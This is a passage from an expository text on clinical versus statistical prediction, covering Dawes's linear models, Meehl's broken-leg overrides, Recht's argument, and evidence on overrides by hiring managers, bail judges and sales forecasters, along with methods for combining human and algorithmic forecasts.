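Equal weights fail in other situations too. The direction of each cue must be known, because a cue with the wrong sign pushes every prediction the wrong way. The cues also need a common scale. Plausible applicants to American graduate schools had exam scores between about 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3 and 4, so adding the raw numbers would make grades almost irrelevant. The choice of weights matters more when cues are negatively correlated. If grades and test scores correlated at −0.5, the two officers' totals would correlate at only 0.5. Irrelevant cues also weaken predictions. If one cue correlates 0.6 with the outcome, adding four unrelated, useless cues lowers the correlation between the sum and the outcome to 0.27.

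Linear rules have trouble when a cue does not point steadily in one direction, for example when both very low and very high values are bad signs. But they can do well even when the correct formula is not linear. In the ellipse study, the experimenters calculated each value by multiplying pairs of features, such as size and greyness, and adding the products. Although the participants heard the right answer after every trial, their judgments had a validity of 0.84, against 0.97 for a plain sum of the features. The sum came close enough because each feature always raised the value.

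Experts still have an important job, which is to choose the cues. Dawes argues that people know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in an equation.

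Dawes knew of only one published exception, in which equations fitted to experts' judgments did not beat the experts. In that study, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 per cent of the firms on average, and the equations about 72 per cent. Several of the ratios had a few extreme values, and when Goldberg rescaled the ratios and reanalysed the data, 72 per cent of the equations beat their loan officers, so the exception depended on how the ratios were scaled. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right about 80 per cent of the firms, more than either the officers or the equations.

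Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the random-weights test on real hiring decisions. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. The candidates had ratings on seven qualities, such as leadership and motivation, and the psychologists combined these into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with random combinations of the same seven scores. In one version they used the same random weights for every candidate in a sample, and in the other they drew new weights for each candidate. They ran each version 10,000 times. These are the validities for predicting supervisors' later ratings of job performance, with averages for the random weights:

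| Method | Company A (231 people) | Company B, 1980–88 (195) | Company B, 1989–99 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Psychologists | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Plain sum | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights for the sample | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Fixed random weights beat the psychologists in 77 per cent of the runs at Company A and in every run at Company B. At Company B the psychologists did hardly better than someone who changes the weights at random for each candidate. Poor weights alone are an unlikely explanation there, since all 10,000 sets of fixed weights did better than the psychologists. Yu and Kuncel blame inconsistency. Alternatively, knowledge of the candidates beyond the seven scores, such as from résumés and personal impressions, may have swayed the psychologists and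 made their forecasts worse.

*Testing the value of expert insight* found no evidence, in data from several organisations, that the average psychologist assessing managers effectively tailored judgments to the company. Assessors often say they do this, which a general formula can't. In every organisation, a simple sum of the ratings predicted job performance better than the assessors did, and so did equations fitted to the assessors' own judgments.

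### Is the finding true by definition?

Recht argues that statistical rules will win almost by definition once both sides agree to score forecasts by their average accuracy on a fixed set of data. This explanation does not depend on the failings of experts.

In Recht's argument, each person has a record x, which contains all the data that a forecaster may use, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster makes a prediction p, and a scoring function S(p, y), chosen in advance, gives the penalty for it. The forecaster's final score is the average penalty over all N people. Two people with identical records must receive the same prediction, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. This makes it possible to sort people into groups with identical records and add up the penalties group by group:

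average penalty = Σₓ (nₓ/N) × [qₓ × S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) × S(pₓ, 0)]

Here nₓ is the number of people with record x, pₓ is the prediction they all receive, and qₓ is their outcome rate, the share of them for whom the event happened. The prediction for one group doesn't affect the penalty for another, so the forecaster can find the best prediction for each group separately. For a given scoring function, the expression in square brackets depends only on pₓ and qₓ, so the best prediction for a group depends only on its outcome rate. With the Brier score, the expression equals (pₓ − qₓ)² + qₓ(1 − qₓ), which is smallest when the prediction equals the outcome rate.

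In Burgess's parole table, for example, 34 per cent of the 88 men with ten points broke parole. A forecaster who knows only the number of points can get the most forecasts right, 66 per cent, by predicting success for all 88. If the forecaster instead reasons that a third of these men will fail, and picks out a third of them on a hunch unrelated to the outcome, only about 55 per cent of the forecasts will be right.

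The same algebra shows how much inconsistency worsens forecasts. Suppose a psychiatrist assesses men with identical records and, depending on the day, gives half of them a 50 per cent chance of success and the other half an 80 per cent chance. Compared with saying 65 per cent every time, this raises the psychiatrist's Brier score by the variance of the forecasts, which is 0.0225. That is about half the improvement from using Burgess's whole table instead of giving every man the overall rate.

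Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of measure determines the best way to predict. It does establish part of Meehl's finding. If an expert and a rule have the same data, and the rule gives the true outcome rate for each group, the expert can do no better than the rule.

But the rules in Meehl's studies did not have the true rates. Recht's best prediction can be worked out only once all the outcomes are known. A real rule has to estimate the rates from earlier cases, which works only if there are enough of them and the new cases resemble the old. Most of the rules did not estimate a rate for each distinct record. Burgess added up points, and Sarbin's clerk used a linear equation. Recht's argument does not guarantee that such shortcuts come close to the true rates. They often do because many cues for things like grades and parole violations point steadily in one direction,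 as Dawes's conditions require, but researchers had to discover this from evidence.

Recht also assumes that both sides have the same data. In most of the studies the experts had more, and the argument then favours them. An expert who knows an additional fact can divide each group into smaller ones, and the best predictions for the smaller groups are on average at least as accurate as the best prediction for the whole. Suppose that 44 of the 88 men with ten points had a job waiting and 5 of these broke parole, while 25 of the other 44 did. A forecaster who knew about the jobs could predict success for the men with a job and failure for the rest, and would be right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for a forecaster who knew only the points.

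An expert who made ideal use of the extra data would therefore have at least matched the rule in all of those studies, and would have beaten it wherever the extra data were informative. Real experts usually tied or lost, which is an empirical finding and not true by definition. Either the extra facts added little predictive accuracy, or the experts' inconsistency and poor weighting cancelled out what the facts could have added.

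## When should a known fact about the case override the rule?

Experts usually gained little from their extra facts, but some facts should clearly change a forecast. In Meehl's example, a sociologist's equation gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation doesn't account for broken legs, and any sensible person would now predict that the professor will stay at home. Psychologists use the term "broken-leg case" for a case where a rare fact that the rule leaves out plainly reverses its prediction. To override the rule is to replace its prediction with one's own.

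Meehl argued in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957) that we should override the formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

### The professor and the patient

Meehl named four features of the broken-leg case that make the override safe. The broken leg is an objective fact, which a doctor can confirm with an X-ray. Its effect is nearly certain, since hardly anyone goes out to see a film just after breaking a leg. The effect does not interact with other factors, so the injury keeps a keen filmgoer at home as surely as it keeps anyone else. The prediction also rests on the common knowledge that people with broken legs have trouble getting about, rather than on a doubtful theory.

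Meehl contrasted the professor with a patient called Jones. A formula gives Jones a 0.75 chance of doing well in treatment, but the staff doubt it because of a speculative reading of his personality. This override has none of the four features. Another psychologist might read Jones differently, and even a correct reading would not make failure nearly certain. The effect of a personality trait may depend on the therapist or the patient's family. The link between the trait and the outcome comes from a theory that many psychologists reject.

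Grove and Meehl say that hardly any decisions about patients or job applicants involve predictions that informed people would call certain. They had to imagine bizarre exceptions, such as predicting that a person who repeatedly scores 75 on IQ tests will not earn a doctorate in theoretical physics.

Many facts fall between the broken leg and the reading of Jones. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives supply shortages and planned promotions as examples of broken-leg facts in business forecasting. Both are objective. A shop left with 50 units by a shortage can sell no more than 50, but the effect of a promotion depends on the discount, the season and what competitors do.

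### How strong the fact has to be

Bayes' theorem shows how far a new fact should move a forecast:

odds given the fact = odds from the rule × (how common the fact is when the event happens ÷ how common it is when the event does not happen)

The further a rule's probability is from 50 per cent, the stronger the evidence needed to reverse its forecast. The professor's 90 per cent chance of going out means odds of 9 to 1, so a broken leg reverses the forecast only if it is more than nine times as common among similar professors who stay at home as among those who go out, and it surely is. Jones's odds of doing well are 3 to 1, so the staff's reading has to be more than three times as common among similar patients who do badly as among those who do well. If the formula had given Jones a 0.55 chance, a ratio of just over 1.2 would have been enough.

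An unreliable reading can fall short of this standard even when it concerns something important. Suppose the formula gives each of 100 patients a 0.75 chance of doing well. Twenty of them have a hidden trait that makes treatment nearly hopeless, and only 2 of the 20 do well, compared with 73 of the other 80. The staff spot the trait in 14 of the 20 patients who have it, but they also wrongly identify it in 24 of the 80 who don't. About 23 of these 38 patients will do well, so success is still the better forecast for them. If the staff predict failure for all 38, they will be right about roughly 66 of the 100 patients, whereas the formula is right about 75. But if a blood test could detect the trait without error, overriding the formula for the 20 patients who have it would raise the number of correct forecasts to 91.

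People may also overestimate how unusual a fact is. In the 1970s the psychology department at the University of Oregon planned to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores were too low. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Dawes first tested the plan. He told his colleagues on the admissions committee that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly included anyone below it who seemed to have a particular strength not reflected in their grades and scores. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of these applicants highly enough to have any chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. The test shows that these strengths were not rare enough to set the applicants apart, though it does not show how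 they would have done as students.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Clinicians have often used the broken leg to defend overrides in general. Grove and Meehl reply with some simple arithmetic. When an expert and a rule give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are both right or both wrong. When they give different answers, exactly one of them is right. So the difference between their scores comes entirely from the cases where they disagree:

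expert's correct forecasts − rule's correct forecasts = D × (2w − 1)

If an expert is right in more than half of the cases where the expert and the rule disagree, the expert must be more accurate than the rule overall. Comparative studies show that experts generally are not more accurate, so Grove and Meehl conclude that experts' overrides tend to be wrong.

This conclusion is slightly too strong, because nearly half of the 136 studies were ties. In an exact tie, w is one half, so the overrides did no harm but were no more accurate than coin tosses.

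Grove and Meehl also say that the argument does not depend on the outcome being yes or no, but it needs some adjustment for numerical forecasts, because an expert can improve most of them and still do worse overall. Suppose a rule's predictions for ten students are each off by 0.5 of a grade, and a counsellor changes all ten. Seven of the new predictions are closer, off by only 0.3, but the other three are off by 1.2, so the total error rises from 5.0 to 5.7.

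Overrides do little good, yet clinicians believe in them. Grove and Meehl say this is because clinicians think of the cases in which they could have corrected the rule's mistake, and overlook the cases in which they would have replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

### Good overrides among bad ones

Grove and Meehl argue that many, perhaps most, of experts' disagreements with the rule come only from weighting the same facts poorly or inconsistently, not from noticing something special about the case. Experts might be right in most true broken-leg cases, where they know a decisive fact that the rule omits, and still predict less accurately than the rule overall, because they make more errors through careless weighting than they avoid in those cases.

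Suppose a rule makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 750 right. An expert departs from it in 150 cases and is right in 60 of them. The rule is right in the other 90, so the expert's total is 750 − 90 + 60, or 720. Now suppose that 30 of the 150 are true broken-leg cases, in which the expert is right 27 times. The other 120 are the result of poor weighting, and the expert is right in only 33 of them. The total depends on which departures the expert's employer allows:

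| Departures allowed | Correct predictions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 750 |
| All 150 | 720 |
| Only the 30 broken-leg cases | 774 |
| Only the 120 misweightings | 696 |

The best policy is to follow the rule except in the broken-leg cases. The worst is to forbid experts to make those exceptions but still let them combine the rest of the evidence in their heads, which they do poorly. An employer could easily make this mistake, and the experts would then lose 27 correct predictions and avoid only three errors.

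You can't see any of this in the overall scores of 750 and 720, which would be the same if the expert had been right in 40 per cent of each kind of departure. In that case the best policy would be to allow no departures. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) makes the related point that an expert can be less accurate than a modern algorithm and still know something that no algorithm could learn from the recorded data. One way to look for such knowledge is to compare pairs of patients who have identical records but different outcomes. If a doctor gives the higher risk to the patient who did worse in clearly more than half of the pairs, the doctor must be using information that is not in the records. If not, there is a case for limiting the doctor's power to override.

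Even experts who have useful information may not know when to rely on it. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have valuable information that it lacks. Someone who gave equal weight to the equation's 90 per cent and their own estimate of zero would give the professor with the broken leg a 45 per cent chance of going to the cinema. On an ordinary Friday, the same averaging would move the forecast away from the equation's for no good reason.

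Grove and Meehl suggest teaching clinicians that the rule generally does better than they do, and that they should set a high threshold for overriding it. Insurance companies already worked in much this way. A physician examined the applicant and made a recommendation, but the company followed a strong actuarial finding if the two conflicted. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether broken-leg overrides improve predictions, although researchers have since collected data on overrides in practice.

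### Keeping a record

Meehl proposed that experts record each override, and how confident they were in it, before anyone knew the outcome. Once enough outcomes were known, their employer could see which kinds of override had usually been right, allow those, and follow the rule in all other cases.

Confidence alone probably won't separate good overrides from bad ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* reports a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy across 36 studies, in which 1,485 clinicians made judgments about mental health or psychological issues. If the same correlation held for the 150 departures in the example, the expert would be right in about 47 per cent of the more confident half and 33 per cent of the less confident half, so even the more confident half would do slightly more harm than good. With a correlation of 0.24,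 the top of the study's confidence interval, the expert would be right in about 52 per cent of the more confident half, and the net benefit would be very small.

*Confidence and certainty in medical diagnoses within acute healthcare*, a review of 77 articles, found that clinicians' confidence was not well calibrated to their accuracy, regardless of experience. But these results cover judgments of every kind, and near-certainty based on an X-ray may be much more reliable than ordinary confidence. It would therefore make sense to record the reason for each override as well, and whether it relied on an objective fact or an interpretation.

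A useful record of overrides takes time. If an expert's overrides were no better than coin tosses, at least 6 out of 8 would be right about one time in seven, but 27 or more out of 30 would almost never be. Some overrides also prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. When a parole board rejects a favourable prediction and keeps a man in prison, nobody finds out whether he would have violated parole.

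Once a fact is shown to improve predictions, the statistician can add it to the rule, and experts no longer need to override the rule to use it. Dawes and colleagues recommend this for any variable that clinicians think the rule has missed, so that people use their judgment to improve the model instead of correcting it case by case. Even something as subjective as how much an interviewer liked the applicant can go into the equation, and the statistician can then test whether it predicts anything.

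In intensive care, doctors' advantage over one scoring system did not carry over to its successor. In a 1989 study, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than APACHE-II, which is based on measurements of the body's functions and on chronic illness. But according to Dawes and colleagues, APACHE-III predicted which patients would survive to leave hospital better than doctors did, though it may not have captured what doctors noticed at the bedside.

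### Many different rare facts

This solution works only for facts that come up often enough to count. If one person in 1,000 has a broken leg on a given evening, a study of 750 people has a 47 per cent chance of including nobody with one. The study would need about 30,000 people to include 30 with broken legs.

Grove and Meehl accept that rarity is no reason to dismiss such facts. They matter to the patient concerned, and together they may be common because there are so many of them. The professor might have a burst pipe at home, a high fever or a flight to catch. If there are 100 unrelated facts like these, and each applies to one person in 1,000, about 95 people in every 1,000 will have at least one. The rule's prediction may be badly wrong for these people, even though hardly any two of them share the same reason.

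*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that when people have information missing from an algorithm's training data, there is reason to think that no algorithm, however sophisticated, can remove the need for their expertise. They may still use that information badly.

An expert who relies on one of these rare facts has no table of frequencies to consult, since nobody has counted how often professors with broken legs go to the cinema. Meehl argued that the expert's probability can still be more than a guess, because a rational probability need not come from a frequency. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had pointed out that "probability" can mean either how often something happens in a class of cases or how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. In the second sense, the professor's chance of going out is close to zero because of what everyone knows about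 broken legs. Physicists likewise had good reason to expect the first atomic bomb to explode, although there were no earlier bombs to count.

The staff who doubt Jones also did not get their probability from a frequency. But their forecast has much weaker support, because their evidence is a disputed theory and an uncertain reading of one patient.

Frequencies matter for checking such forecasts. Recht objects that Meehl lets clinicians use new knowledge in any way they like but still judges them by their average success. But a clinic deciding which overrides to allow is setting a policy for many patients, so it needs to know how well that policy works across all of them.

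The clinic can check even very rare facts by grouping them, but choosing the group raises the reference-class problem again. A group of all confident overrides would mix broken legs with doubts about people like Jones, while a group limited to professors with broken legs might contain a single case. "Physical obstacles" would be a reasonable compromise, since it could include broken legs, fevers and burst pipes. Suppose experts gave people with such obstacles a 5 per cent chance of going out, and the clinic has 60 of these forecasts on record. If about three of the 60 people went out, the experts' probabilities were sound, even though none came from a table. If 20 went out, the obstacles were much less decisive than the experts believed.

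## What happens when experts are allowed to override or adjust the rule?

The evidence on overrides in practice comes from employers, courts and manufacturers whose staff see a rule's prediction and may depart from it. Most departures did harm or made little difference, but some kinds helped, and a minority of people did better than the rule.

### Managers and a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated 48 per cent of them green (high potential), 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

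The firms' main worry was turnover. Half of the workers who left had stayed 99 days or less, and every firm paid for training that often lasted several weeks. The test helped, since people hired after its introduction stayed about 25 per cent longer than similar people hired without it.

Hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired counted as an exception, as did hiring a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers whose stays were 6 to 7 per cent shorter. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, the managers who made more of them should have hired workers who stayed longer. The test also helped less at locations where managers made more exceptions. Stays lengthened by about 26 per cent at locations with an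 average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

Managers were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so other differences between them could explain part of this pattern. The researchers also could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the pattern held in groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where this was less likely. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this at the six firms with data on output per hour.

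These managers did not supervise the people they hired, and the jobs consisted of a single simple task. Managers who work alongside their recruits, or who fill more complex jobs, may have more useful knowledge to weigh against a test result.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Exceptions are hard to check directly, because a green applicant passed over for a yellow one usually never does the job, which leaves no outcome to compare. Hoffman and colleagues could make some of these comparisons because managers hired some of the passed-over applicants in a later month. The greens among them stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, which could easily be chance. The differences were clearer when the comparison was with reds. Passed-over greens stayed 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows 12 per cent longer.

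Courts face the same difficulty with defendants whom judges jail before trial. Researchers call it the selective labels problem, and ignoring it can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants, 20 of whom would get into trouble. A judge who has information the algorithm lacks detains 10 of the 100, including 6 of the 20. Of the 90 people the judge releases, 14 get into trouble, or about 16 per cent. A researcher who took this as the algorithm's failure rate would understate the true rate of 20 per cent by crediting the algorithm with the judge's insight.

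Economists get round this by relying on the more or less random assignment of cases to judges in many courts. Suppose a judge releases 80 per cent of all defendants, and 20 per cent of those released get into trouble. To compare the judge with an algorithm, researchers need to know what would happen if the court instead released the 80 per cent of defendants with the lowest risk scores. No judge releases everyone in that group, but some release 80 per cent of it, others 90 per cent and others 95 per cent. If 14, 16 and 17 per cent of the people they release from this group get into trouble, extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives 18 per cent. The judge has therefore done two percentage points worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate.

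Holding the release rate fixed also separates skill from leniency. A judge who wants to release more people but ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does performs equally well in the comparison.

### Judges and risk scores

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with bail judges who decided on their own. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, summarises the main results. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and too strict with low-risk people whose current charge was serious. In simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. A model trained to imitate the judges also outperformed them, as Goldberg's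 equations had outperformed the clinicians they imitated.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges who had access to a risk score, using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges were legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release.

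Compared with following the algorithm's ranking at the same release rates, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. That is roughly 750 more defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. They also estimate that nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides no better than random ones.

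These shares depend on the method of extending the line across judges. Without it, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from none to 98 per cent, depending on how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The results were similar when the researchers drew the line in other ways, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed Kleinberg's data with weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That minimum is consistent with the higher figure from the other city, but it shows how much the estimates depend on assumptions about judges' aims.

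### Adjusting sales forecasts

Companies that forecast sales learn how much of each product customers bought whatever the forecast was, so they don't have the problem of missing outcomes. For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Software produced the initial forecasts, and staff adjusted 75 per cent of them on average. At the food company they adjusted 91 per cent.

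Outside the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. This modest gain was the net effect of some very useful changes and many useless or harmful ones. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy. Small ones made little difference, and *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which uses the same data, reports that they often reduced accuracy. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that large changes take nerve, because senior managers will notice if they go wrong, so forecasters tend to make them only when they have reliable news about something important. Many of the small changes seemed to be tinkering by forecasters who wanted to show that they were doing their job.

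Downward adjustments also helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. For example, a forecaster might raise a forecast from 600 units to 650 when sales turned out to be 580, increasing the error from 20 units to 70. The likely reason is optimism, perhaps picked up from colleagues in marketing who were enthusiastic about a promotion. If the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

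Fildes and Goodwin had the advantage of choosing that policy after seeing the results. But Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and again found that upward adjustments were more likely to do harm than downward ones. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. There was little evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues.

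The retailer's forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than the most likely sales, and calling the result a forecast. Judged as forecasts, their upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32 to 65 per cent. An override can look like a mistake when the person making it has a different goal from the one the rule was designed for, which is why Angelova and colleagues chose a court where the law allows only one goal.

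### Testing for knowledge that the algorithm lacks

Crude or inconsistent judgment can hide an expert's useful knowledge. Suppose a patient's outcome depends equally on a blood test and on how ill the patient looks, and only the blood test is in the records. A doctor who uses both badly may predict the outcome less accurately than an algorithm that makes perfect use of the blood test alone.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* turns the comparison of matched patients into a statistical test. The researchers pair patients with nearly identical records and calculate the total error of the doctor's decisions. They then toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two decisions, recalculate the total error, and repeat the process many times. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the records, the swapped decisions should do about as well as the real ones. Suppose there are 20 pairs in which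 the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed to be in hospital. If the doctor admitted the right patient in 15 of the pairs, random swapping would do at least as well only about 2 per cent of the time.

The researchers applied the test to emergency patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score based on nine recorded facts was arguably more accurate than the doctors at identifying which patients needed to stay in hospital. Yet the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions drew on relevant information missing from the score. The test has a weakness, because the paired patients are rarely identical. If a doctor admits the patient whose records look slightly worse, that choice may be counted as evidence of extra information even though the algorithm already used those records.

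Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extend the idea from pairs to larger groups. They sort cases into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than chance, and use the expert's opinion only in groups where it does predict the outcome. Suppose half of the patients in one group have a collapsed lung, and a doctor's yes-or-no opinion is right for 70 per cent of them. The algorithm can do no better than give everyone a 50 per cent chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. Giving 70 per cent to the patients the doctor picks out and 30 per cent to the rest improves the score to 0.21.

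In an experiment on diagnosing collapsed lungs from chest X-rays, Alur and colleagues found that people did not beat the algorithms on average, but that human judgment improved on the algorithm's predictions in groups making up nearly 30 per cent of the patients. A hospital could identify these groups in advance and use a doctor's opinion only for them. The doctor would then not have to know when to override the algorithm, which people seem to find hardest.

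### People and algorithms as a team

When people decide how to use an algorithm's advice, the combination often does worse than the algorithm alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. This suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

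In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than people who did not, but still much less accurately than the algorithm. An algorithm's advice can therefore improve people's predictions even when their changes to that advice reduce accuracy.

The first randomized field trial of a risk score in court found no benefit. In 1,891 cases, judges made decisions with or without recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool. Judges with the tool followed it 70 per cent of the time, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no significant difference in how often the two sets of decisions were mistaken. The judges' overrides may not have been to blame, and discouraging them may not have helped. An analysis of the trial by Eli Ben-Michael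 and colleagues (2025) found that the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than judges deciding alone, because it called for cash bail too readily.

Recommendations can also influence decisions without changing anyone's prediction. The economist Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation and found that recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. A likely reason is that judges expect less blame if a defendant they released on the algorithm's recommendation goes on to offend.

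In medicine, the results are similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jason Abaluck and others, which found that measurable differences between patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, did not justify most of their doctors' departures from treatment guidelines. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they also received background information about the patient.

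### Averaging instead of overriding

An employer can also use an expert's knowledge by averaging the expert's forecast with the rule's in every case. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch tested this in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990) on five business forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales of catalogue clothing. In all five, a combination of the statistical model's forecast and the manager's did better than either alone. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two. They proposed giving the model and the manager equal weight as a rule of thumb.

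The benefit comes from errors cancelling out, so how much weight each forecast deserves depends on the size of its errors and on how far the two sets of errors go together. Suppose forecasts A and B are right on average, their errors have standard deviations σA and σB, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. If A gets weight w and B gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is:

w²σA² + (1 − w)²σB² + 2w(1 − w)ρσAσB

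This is smallest when the weight on A is:

w = (σB² − ρσAσB) / (σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

Suppose the rule is forecast A, with a typical error of 1.0, and the expert is forecast B, with a typical error of 1.5:

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the expert | Typical error with the best weights | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
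| 0.5 | 14% | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.15 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, the expert should get almost a third of the weight despite being much less accurate, and the combined error is 17 per cent smaller than the rule's. At a correlation of 0.5, the expert's weight falls to 14 per cent and the gain almost disappears. At 0.67 or above, the expert should get no weight. Equal weighting works well when the two forecasts are about equally accurate, because the formula then gives equal weights whatever the correlation. But in this example it beats the rule alone only if the correlation is below 0.25.

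The formula assumes that neither forecast is consistently too high or too low. Sales forecasters who are too optimistic violate this assumption, so a company should correct their bias before averaging. Fildes and colleagues found in 2025 that this kind of correction improved the adjusted forecasts.

A hospital may also find it hard to tell how independent its doctors and its algorithm are of each other. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that medical records contain traces of what doctors already suspect, such as an unplanned blood test. They describe an early commercial model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. On the scale that Mossman used for predictions of violence, its accuracy was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For the subset made before any sign that staff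 were planning treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The two figures cover different sets of predictions, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the model relied on doctors' suspicions. An updated version lost only about 0.02 in a similar test. But if an algorithm relies on doctors' suspicions, averaging its prediction with a doctor's prediction counts the same suspicion twice.

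A plain average is too cautious when two forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance before any evidence is considered, and two forecasters with unrelated evidence each put it at 70 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, the combined evidence makes the event about 84 per cent likely, but the average is still 70. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, describe how their team in a forecasting tournament dealt with this by pushing averages away from 50 per cent. This helped most with large crowds of people working independently, but it did not help with teams of top forecasters, who had already shared what they knew.

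Mellers and colleagues also report cases where combining human judgment with models improved predictions. A combination of polls, models, experts and betting markets predicted six American presidential elections more accurately than any of them alone. In another project, a model that included people's estimates predicted the results of clinical trials for vaccines and other treatments better than a purely statistical model.

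Averaging the expert's prediction with the rule's suits ordinary disagreements, where the expert may have a little information that the rule omits but cannot say exactly what it is. If the expert knows of a decisive fact that the rule omits, such as a broken leg, the expert's prediction should still replace the rule's outright.

### Which overrides help

How often people override a rule is a poor guide to how well they do it. The bail judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had about as much experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm left out. Angelova and colleagues used the recorded data to build a model of each group's decisions. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests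 that their departures from it reflected real insight, the quality that C measures in the lens model. The other judges did worse than their model, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had.

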